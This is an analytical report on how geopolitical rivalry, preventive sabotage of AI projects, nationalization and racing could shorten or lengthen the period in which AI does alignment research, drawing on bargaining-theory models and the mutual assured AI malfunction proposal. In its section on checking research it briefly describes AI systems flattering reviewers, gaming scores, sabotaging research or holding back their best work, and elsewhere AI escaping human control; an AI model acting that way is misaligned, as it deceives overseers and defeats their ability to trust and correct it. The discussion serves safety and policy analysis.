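# Geopolitical escalation, preventive sabotage and nationalization during AI-accelerated research

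## The period when AI can do alignment research, and what states could do to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a substantial part of the work of building new AI systems, and AI companies plan to use the same labor to make later systems safe. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this approach. It requires a period of months or years when AI systems are good enough to do useful safety research but still too weak to escape human control. Governments could end that period, shorten it, lengthen it or use it for other purposes. They could sabotage or attack a rival state's leading AI project, take over the companies on their own soil, or claim those companies' computers and staff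 in a military crisis.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The problem exists because developers shape a modern AI system's behavior through training rather than writing it line by line. They train a large model on a lot of data, reward the outputs they want, and then test the result to see how it behaves. A system can pass those tests and still behave differently in situations they didn't cover. Some researchers look for training methods that instill the intended aims or for ways to read a model's internal workings. Others work on control, meaning restrictions and monitoring that should hold even if a system's aims are wrong.

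A frontier developer is a company that trains models at the leading edge of capability. Few companies can do this, because training takes enormous computing power ("compute"), which in practice means data centers full of specialized chips. The same chips run the finished models, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once, each on its own research task. AI research labor is the work those copies do. Compute and the speed at which people can check the results both limit the amount of this labor. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were at work at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

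### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the case for relying on this labor in a series of essays called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI labor produces more capable AI systems, which supply better labor for the next round. In the safety loop, AI labor goes into alignment research and other protections, which let people safely use more capable systems to improve the protections further. He most fears a capabilities loop that runs at the speed of AI while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans". Those humans would run out of time unless safety needed little work or developers held capabilities back a long way.

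Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI systems can contribute a great deal to safety but could not disempower humanity, given the defenses then in place. Systems above this range may be even better at alignment research, but they could take control, so everyone's safety would depend on their not trying to, which alignment research was supposed to ensure beforehand. The alignment window is the calendar time that frontier AI spends in the sweet spot. Its length depends on how fast capabilities rise and on the defenses, since better monitoring or stronger computer security raises the capability level at which a system becomes uncontrollable.

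The milestone to aim for within the window is what Carlsmith, borrowing from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. If people could work out unaided how to build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, they could also build an alignment MVP, which is no harder, and have it help with the rest. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build an MVP. But Carlsmith allows that research at the level of top humans may not be enough to align a superintelligence, however much of it is done. In that case, a longer window would mainly yield evidence that nobody should build superintelligence, at least without some other source of help.

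He expects a useful system to exist before a dangerous one, or at least no later. He thinks any AI capable of wresting control from humanity would also be capable of top-level alignment research, so somebody would probably have had such a system for some period before the disaster. His argument doesn't rule out a very short period, and people may fail to get good research out of a system capable of it.

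That difficulty comes largely from checking the research. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging. But some of it is conceptual, with few ways to test an argument except by thinking more about it, and human experts already disagree about which existing work is good. A system trained on reviewers' approval may learn to flatter them or game the score. One with hostile aims could sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Carlsmith would automate the testable research first, then use large amounts of it to improve the methods for checking the rest. He also lists simpler ways to fail, for which he admits he has no clever response: too few examples of good alignment work to train on, too little compute and staff, or too little time even with a working MVP.

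### How long the window might last

In Cotra's default trajectory, about 12 months pass between the automation of AI research and a superintelligence that nobody could control. The episode summary from 80,000 Hours gives the interval as "perhaps a year or less". She says that using AI for safety requires a window of at least six months to a year, and that people have to notice when they are approaching it. If a system went from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks of crossing some threshold, people would have no time to respond.

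The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. AI might become superb at improving AI but remain poor at everything else, and the months would then pass without much useful safety work. Cotra worries less about this for alignment than for fields such as moral philosophy or policy design, because much safety research closely resembles the machine learning research that companies are already automating.

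The 12 months are a forecaster's judgment, not a measurement. She has a good record (she had recently placed third of 413 participants in a contest on AI developments), and she does not think 12 months would be enough. She would prefer the transition to take ten or twenty years, with capability rising gradually throughout, because a long halt followed by a restart could bring a sudden jump. She also thinks a pause can be partial, since the share of AI labor spent on making AI more capable can be anywhere from zero to nearly all of it. She thinks the most likely failure is that companies under competitive pressure never move much labor to safety. As an illustration, she described to 80,000 Hours a hypothetical company with the equivalent of 100,000 very smart workers, of whom perhaps 100 work on safety.

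The period has no sharp start date. If it starts when AI gives alignment researchers real help, it had already started by October 2025, when Cotra said that safety researchers she knew were getting large speedups. Her 12 months start later, when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at a leading company.

### The degree of automation in late 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached that later point. OpenAI's goal is an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic has gone further than its rivals in publishing figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that outsiders track how much AI research AI performs. Anthropic's index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no human in the loop. At level 4, the AI "leads", meaning it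 completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reported. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, where AI does large pieces under close direction, or above, and none was at level 5. A Claude-based agent sorted the 15,000 tasks behind these numbers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, so Anthropic relied on its own model to grade that model's contribution.

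An outside check followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that Cotra has since joined, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. The company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall estimate was also close to a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative,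 so readers have to take much of this on trust.

A doubled pace is still some way from full automation. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the benchmark index could exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

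The more dramatic numbers are also less reliable. Staff in informal polls rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR gave these answers very little weight, and in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey. Counts of code are also misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. But a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of their code, because much of the extra code has little value. Human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

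Other evidence suggests that outsiders have underestimated the pace. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra wrote in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The blogger thezvi quoted her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and added that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Recursive self-improvement, like intelligence recursion, means fully autonomous AI research in which systems design their successors. The extrapolation assumes no new bottleneck appears. METR saw no evidence of a serious one in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding.

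Nearly all of these figures concern capabilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not capture whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. One result bears directly on safety research. According to The Next Web, AI agents closed 97% of the measured gap on a single research problem, while two human researchers closed 23%. Carlsmith expects AI to handle problems with a measurable gap well, so the result is little evidence about the conceptual work that he expects to be harder.

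### A formula for usable alignment work

The amount of alignment research that a window yields depends on its length, on how much AI research labor is available, on where that labor goes and on how much of the output people can rely on:

usable alignment work = months × AI research labor per month × share given to alignment × fraction that is sound and usable

Take some invented numbers. The window lasts 12 months, a developer has 100 units of AI research labor a month, a tenth of it goes to alignment, and half of the results are sound:

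12 × 100 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 60 units

The unit is arbitrary, so the 60 is only a baseline for comparison. The 12 months match Cotra's default. The share of a tenth is close to Anthropic's figures. Raj reported that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development went to safety, as did about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven work. Safety is a wider category than alignment, and the company cautions that some safety research needs human time more than chips. Cotra's imagined 100 workers in 100,000 would make the share 0.1%. The one-half used for the soundness fraction is a placeholder with no comparable measurement behind it.

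Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. They also affect one another. Adding AI labor without adding human reviewers will probably reduce the fraction of that work that is sound. Moving labor from capabilities to alignment raises alignment's share and adds months by slowing capabilities. Labor per month is an average, and in a period of acceleration most of the work comes late, when the systems are closest to being dangerous. No one knows how many units would be enough, so the formula is useful for ranking situations but not for showing that any of them is safe.

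Sabotage or a military attack can end or interrupt the period in which the targeted developer can use AI for alignment research. If capability research and alignment research stop together, the developer still has the remaining months of that period when work resumes, unless another developer has entered the riskier zone in the meantime.

A capability ceiling is a level of AI capability that states stay below because they fear sabotage, whether or not they have agreed to it. It could result from mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any bid for sole dominance in AI. If the ceiling fell inside the sweet spot for AI alignment research, that period would last longer. But AI would do less alignment work each month, since the systems would stay weaker and developers might have to give up compute. The total would rise only if the added months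 made up for the lower monthly output.

When a government takes control of a developer, either by nationalization or gradually, through means such as contracts and orders, officials gain a say over the share. They could order it raised or put military uses first. The sound fraction also changes, because it depends on which researchers stay and who is allowed to check their results.

Crisis mobilization is the emergency transfer of compute, models and staff to military, intelligence or cyber work. It reduces the share of AI labor that goes to alignment research, which might then receive less than before even if the total amount of AI labor grew.

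## Why a lead in automated AI research could provoke a rival state

A state that falls behind in automated AI research may expect to grow weaker relative to the leader every month, and its government may decide to act while it still can. This can happen even if the leader is not planning an attack, as long as the leader is on course to become so powerful that nobody could hold it to its promises.

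Suppose one country's developers are six months ahead of another's and both improve at the same pace. If AI then doubles the leader's pace, which is roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, the leader makes 24 months of progress at the old rate over the next year while the follower makes 12, and the lead grows from six months to 18. It would grow more slowly if the follower automated its own research, or copied or stole the leader's work. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think there is some chance that the United States would pull ahead through this kind of compounding.

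The follower's government then has to consider what the leader would do with its lead. Some writers expect the lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one state could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. The leader could promise never to use such an advantage, but once it had the advantage, its rivals could no longer punish it for breaking the promise.

### The commitment problem

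War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why they may fail to reach one. Each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one side will later have good reason to break an acceptable deal and no higher authority can enforce it.

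In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state divide something of value in each of an endless series of periods. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war decides every later division. The rising state would win a war today with probability p₁ and from the next period on with a higher probability, p₂. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state will give up without a fight. The most it can offer beforehand is everything in dispute for a single period. The declining state does better by fighting now if

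δp₂ − p₁ > k(1 − δ)²

Here k is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the states value the next period relative to the current one. For patient states, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to 0, because a one-time cost is small compared with an endless stream of benefits.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, makes war more expensive by having it destroy a fraction d of the benefits for good. If s is the coming rise in the other side's chance of winning, a patient state fights when

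s × (1 − d) > d

The rise must exceed 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of the value, and 1 if war destroys half. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so in this model no shift in power justifies a war that destructive.

Powell shows more generally that bargaining can break down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. A rising state can compensate its rival for a small loss of power as it happens, but it can't compensate it in advance for a very large one. AI that compressed years of progress into months would produce an unusually fast shift if research progress turned into military or political power just as fast.

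In Fearon's model, a declining state can have a reason to act against its rival without any misunderstanding between them. It "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, on terms set by a stronger rival, even though it doesn't expect to be invaded. A leading AI power could sincerely want peace and still give its rival this reason to act.

Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but the promise wouldn't have been credible because Russia would have had little reason to keep it once it was stronger. Fearon argues that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

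He also describes a way out, in which the rising state transfers or limits the sources of its new strength, much as European powers once let their rivals make compensating gains in territory. A state leading in AI might do the equivalent by sharing technology or computing power, though it would give up some of its lead.

Promises alone are harder to make credible. Patell and Guest argue that a public pledge reassures a rival only if breaking it would harm the country that made it more than dominance would benefit it. Damage to a country's reputation may be trivial by comparison, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. The next government could also have different aims, or the same officials could change theirs once dominance came within reach. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the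 United States will achieve it and whether the United States would then threaten their survival. Modest reassurance might then keep those rivals from attacking, and it would need to last only until the balance of power changed again.

### Preventive and preemptive attacks

A state attacks preventively in response to a threat that will mature later, and preemptively because the side that strikes first has the better chance of winning. Fearon compares states in the preemptive case to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust the other's word. In his model, no peaceful arrangement is stable once attacking first improves a side's odds of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

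Powell traces both preventive and preemptive attacks to a shift in power. In the preventive case, the shift happens because armies or economies grow at different rates. In the preemptive case, a state that keeps bargaining gives its rival the chance to strike first, which immediately lowers the state's odds of winning.

Sabotaging a data center a year before its owner could dominate anyone would be preventive, while disabling it because a cyberattack seemed hours away would be preemptive. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common and important in history. Writers on AI don't always distinguish the two terms. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops superintelligence, though most of that risk is preventive in Fearon's terms.

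### When a rival would act

A state that fears an AI lead can do things short of war, such as damaging a data center in secret, and war is then a risk of acting and not the act itself. A simple inequality captures the choice. The rival acts when

Δ × L > c + q × W

Δ is the amount by which the action reduces the leader's chance of dominance, L is the rival's loss if the leader dominates it, c is the direct loss from acting, q is the chance that the action leads to war, and W is the loss from that war.

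With the invented values L = 100, W = 150, c = 2 and q = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.1 × 150 = 17. If sabotage would cut the leader's chance of dominance by 0.3, the left-hand side is 30 and the rival acts. A cut of only 0.1 makes the left-hand side 10, so the rival does not act. The threshold is a cut of 0.17.

In this example, the rival may risk war even though war is worse than domination, because the chance of war is only 0.1. If that chance were 0.2, the right-hand side would be 32 and the rival wouldn't act even for a cut of 0.3. Now suppose the war would be nuclear and W is 1,000. At q = 0.1 the right-hand side is 102, which is more than the rival could gain by removing the threat entirely. But if covert sabotage carried only a 1% chance of war, the right-hand side would fall to 12, and a cut of 0.3 would again be enough. So fear of nuclear war may deter an open attack but not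 covert sabotage.

The inequality leaves out the value of waiting for better information, and every term in it is an estimate. According to a study by RAND, an American research organization, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), leaders "might roll the iron dice" under two conditions. They would have to believe that a rival's artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as people at most mental tasks, would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction. They would also have to believe that they could stop it by force without setting off a general war. These beliefs correspond to a large L and a small q.

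An earlier paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), puts the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms, but finds that such a war is more likely to start as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader would then be the attacker, striking a rival that was about to catch up. One possible reason is that a state with AGI could attack at lower cost and with less fear of retaliation. By contrast, Patell and Guest note that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, consider preventive action highly likely.

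### How racing lowers safety effort

A lagging state can also try to win the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how this affects safety. Each team in the model has a fixed level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's progress is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the most progress builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work as intended, everyone suffers a disaster.

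The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Enmity runs from 0, where a team is equally happy with a rival's safe AI and its own, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's skill, the equilibrium is

leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4 instead, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If the leader chose a higher safety level in either case, the follower would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. When the lead is zero, the leader spends nothing on safety.

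Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger and, less obviously, that better information about every team's capabilities increases it. In their simple model, one winner takes everything, and no team can pause, share its safety methods or attack a competitor.

Together with Fearon's argument, this implies a tradeoff for the leading state. A large lead gives it room for precautions, including time and compute for alignment research, but also gives its rival more reason to act. The rival may be reassured by a narrow lead, but the leader then has little room to slow down. Lower enmity makes losing the race less frightening, which gives the rival less reason to act and makes it easier for the leader to slow down.

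### The case for racing and the case against

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would give a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gains that control, and that somebody else is racing or will. Some add that AGI would bring great benefits in medicine and economic growth, so it would be better to have it earlier. Others expect AI to accelerate its own development, which would leave anyone who falls behind little time to catch up.

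One supporting argument is that alignment researchers may need frontier systems, both to study and to employ as researchers, in which case slowing AI down would also slow alignment research. This is a reasonable point about when the window for alignment research opens, but a race would also shorten that window.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, using payoffs in which only the order of the numbers matters. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing.

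They reply that this leaves out most of the harm from racing. Racing raises the risk of losing control of AI, of someone misusing it to seize power, of preventive war and of slower social breakdown, and the winner faces these risks too. If they lower both sides' payoffs by 1.5 whenever either side races, a state whose rival holds back gets 2.5 from racing and 3 from restraint. If the rival races, the state gets 0.5 from racing and −1.5 from restraint, so each state now does best by matching the other's choice.

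The dispute is over what a state expects of its rival and whether it can change the rival's mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted if the rival is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and argue that if one country races, the other becomes more likely to. For similar reasons, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes from a series of game models that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. AGI Rideout, a strategy RAND published in 2026, is a course between racing and restraint. The United States would neither try to win the race nor slow it, and would invest in resilience and in countering its adversaries' AI-enabled forces.

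*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, includes opposing views on whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when states can't tell how capable their rivals are, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security.

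Kreps's argument holds for wars caused by miscalculation. It is much weaker for wars caused by the commitment problem, which can arise even between states that know everything about each other and gets worse as power shifts faster. Greater clarity can even lead to war. Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman similarly find that information lowers safety.

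### Whether automated research would bring a decisive advantage

Fearon, whose theory explains why a coming shift in power can cause war, doubts that AGI would produce such a shift between nuclear powers. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, he argues that a state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its enemy's weapons in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defense. He thinks both are unlikely even with AGI.

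A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons elsewhere. A missile shield would face similar countermeasures, and an enemy could smuggle a bomb past it. Fearon thinks only something close to mind control would remove the danger.

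Fearon also does not expect economic growth to let a leading state overpower a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

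If he is right, both parts of Powell's condition favour peace. AGI would change the balance of power less than its owners hope, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than a fifth of what the states were fighting over. Inventions also take time to become weapons, because factories have to build them and armed forces have to learn to use them. An 18-month research lead could therefore become a much shorter lead in usable power.

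His argument has limits, most of which he acknowledges. AGI could still help a state seize less vital territory or break into an enemy's military networks. Even a modest improvement in first-strike odds could start a new arms race and make a crisis more dangerous. He is also arguing about what AGI could do, but a decision to attack depends on what leaders believe it could do. Karl Mueller stresses this difference in the same collection. Similarly, when Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran the exercises described in *Infinite Potential* on how the US government should respond to AGI, participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise bear no consequences, but their disagreement shows how much the choice of response depends on an assumption that nobody can yet test.

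### The US–China gap and Beijing's aims

The gap between the United States and China is hard to reduce to one number. RAND (2026) counts five related races in AI, including those to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI and to spread AI through the economy. A country could be behind in one and ahead in another. The three usual measures of the gap also matter differently for preventive action. The quality of the best models shows who leads now. The stock of chips limits how many automated researchers each side can run, and so how quickly the lead can compound. Investment determines how many chips each side will have later.

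Patell and Guest wrote in February 2026 that the United States had several advantages in AI development, but said only that there was "some chance" it would acquire powerful AI significantly before other countries. They did not estimate the gap in months, and even a precise figure would be of little use without an estimate of how fast each side's research was speeding up. In the example at the start of this section, a six-month lead tripled in a year because only one side had automated its research.

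It is also uncertain whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence. The calls to race that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect come from the United States. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and the government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. These documents are poor evidence of Chinese aims, though they are good evidence of American ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, although they granted that the rhetoric had moved in that direction. Patell and Guest say that some actors outside the United States want to build powerful AI, but that is a much weaker claim than saying their governments have made it a national goal.

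If China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy and armed forces, one premise of the American case for racing is wrong, but the danger of preventive action remains. A government that had not entered the race would have less hope of catching up, so it might see more reason to interfere if it believed the American lead threatened its survival. It might also assume that the US government controls whatever American companies build. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

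## Mutual assured AI malfunction: the threat, the red line and its credibility

A state might not try to dominate others with AI if its rivals are likely to interfere with its project before it succeeds. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed itself.

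### The proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a superintelligence project threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. The builders may be able to overpower every other country if they keep control of the system, and everyone's survival is at risk if they lose it. A rival government that understands this will try to disable the project before either happens.

MAIM's proposers present it partly as a description of the existing situation, in which states have the motive and already have the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) list those means in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. Frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. Most developers guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.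 *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposers' article in TIME, predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime", but it also urges the United States to make its own threat clear. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find it unclear whether the original paper is about how states will behave or how they should. The forecast could be right even if the policy is bad, because states might sabotage each other without becoming any safer.

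Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the threat as an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, since a government has to know what its rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run. If that isn't enough, the government moves to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centers, and finally to wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, argues that small early steps give the target a chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether it needs to do anything harsher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay, though Abecassis doesn't claim to speak for the institute.

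Several further measures should keep the standoff stable. Governments would discuss which projects they find intolerable and how they would respond. They would learn to distinguish a project pursuing superintelligence from a data center that only runs consumer services. They would also put data centers in rural areas, where a strike would kill fewer civilians, as Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Later, agreed inspections could replace some spying.

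Under MAIM, states would avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them. A government that could protect its project from sabotage would have less reason to fear its rivals, and those rivals might attack before it finished the fortifications.

Sabotage is one of three parts of the strategy. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarizes the other two as preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities and advanced chips, and keeping the United States competitive. So the United States would keep building AI up to the point where a rival would intervene.

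The proposal rejects a simple moratorium on the grounds that a voluntary halt is unlikely to hold. Hendrycks and Khoja say that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept one without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. The proposal also rejects a government race for sole control of superintelligence, such as the proposed Manhattan Project for AI. Other states would face either domination or the risk of a catastrophe if they let the project continue, so they would probably attack it.

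In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercion starts with the state that seeks total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defense. Few governments see it that way today. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, since MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments had seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities by the time they accepted MAD, and they may have to decide about superintelligence without a comparable demonstration.

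### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Under MAD, a state retaliates after suffering a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call such action preemption, though most of it would be preventive in Fearon's sense.

Mazarr thinks the change reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because neither could expect to escape retaliation for a first strike, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the normal way to enforce the rules.

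*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast into a formula. Suppose a state considers a nuclear first strike that has probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. Success is worth V, failure brings losses of D, and the attempt costs I either way. The strike is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

If I = 1 and D = 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of working (π = 0.9) is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 112. If most of the enemy's weapons would survive, so that π is 0.1, the prize must be worth more than 9,010. The enemy's ability to retaliate makes attacking unattractive, and the state can survive by waiting.

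In the paper's model of an AGI race, the follower can't safely wait. If the leader builds an AGI it can control, the follower is left with almost nothing and can't retaliate. If the leader's AGI escapes control, the follower shares in the disaster. This result depends on AGI bringing absolute domination. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive, the follower can still retaliate and has less reason for sabotage.

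Wildeford and Delaney compare nuclear deterrence with MAIM on seven points. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation, the victim can see it coming, and it's clear who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive and almost certainly reach their targets. Nuclear weapons don't escape control by themselves, and both sides understand the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they have doubts about the other three points.

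Some of these objections assume that MAIM depends on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can spoil a rival's project without having survived an attack first, and that fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who would carry it out. They are right about a single act of sabotage. But they also want states to use mild interventions to communicate growing discomfort, which works only if the target knows who is responsible. A laboratory that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will fix the fault and carry on.

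Visibility and a clear trigger matter even more under MAIM than under MAD, because a government would sabotage an AI project based on a forecast of superintelligence rather than in response to an attack.

### Can a rival see the danger coming?

The MIRI essay sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on Mazarr's earlier work. A state shouldn't be able to take the forbidden action without crossing the red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state has to believe that its rival is able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the state's expected gain, and its leaders must care about both.

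Monitoring is difficult because the easiest things to count may be poor measures of progress. Spies can look for data centers, chips and computing power, but Arnold argues in his AI Frontiers essay that new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data could matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company developed for much less than frontier models cost in the United States. Its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

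A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a superintelligence project, or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until its rival is dominant. False alarms would be common even if its intelligence service were quite accurate. Suppose the service examines 20 suspicious projects, only one of which is close to superintelligence. If it recognizes a dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time, it can expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false.

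Abecassis thinks fully autonomous research might reach superintelligence before a rival noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, which they consider plenty of time for sabotage. Cotra's estimate of about 12 months is in that range. But within that time, a government has to detect the project, agree on what the evidence means and prepare an attack.

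MAIM addresses poor information through inspections, which states would demand from their rivals under threat of sabotage. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because the threat is to act when a rival crosses the line, and a state needs the inspections to know when that has happened. A state could threaten a rival's other assets to force it to accept inspectors, but that would be a broader form of blackmail, which the rival would have good reason to resist.

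Spying methods that reveal how advanced a laboratory is can also help a rival steal its ideas, so the target may treat ordinary monitoring as an attempt to win the race. Laboratories will have reason to hide their progress, and governments may spread false information to make their projects look less advanced.

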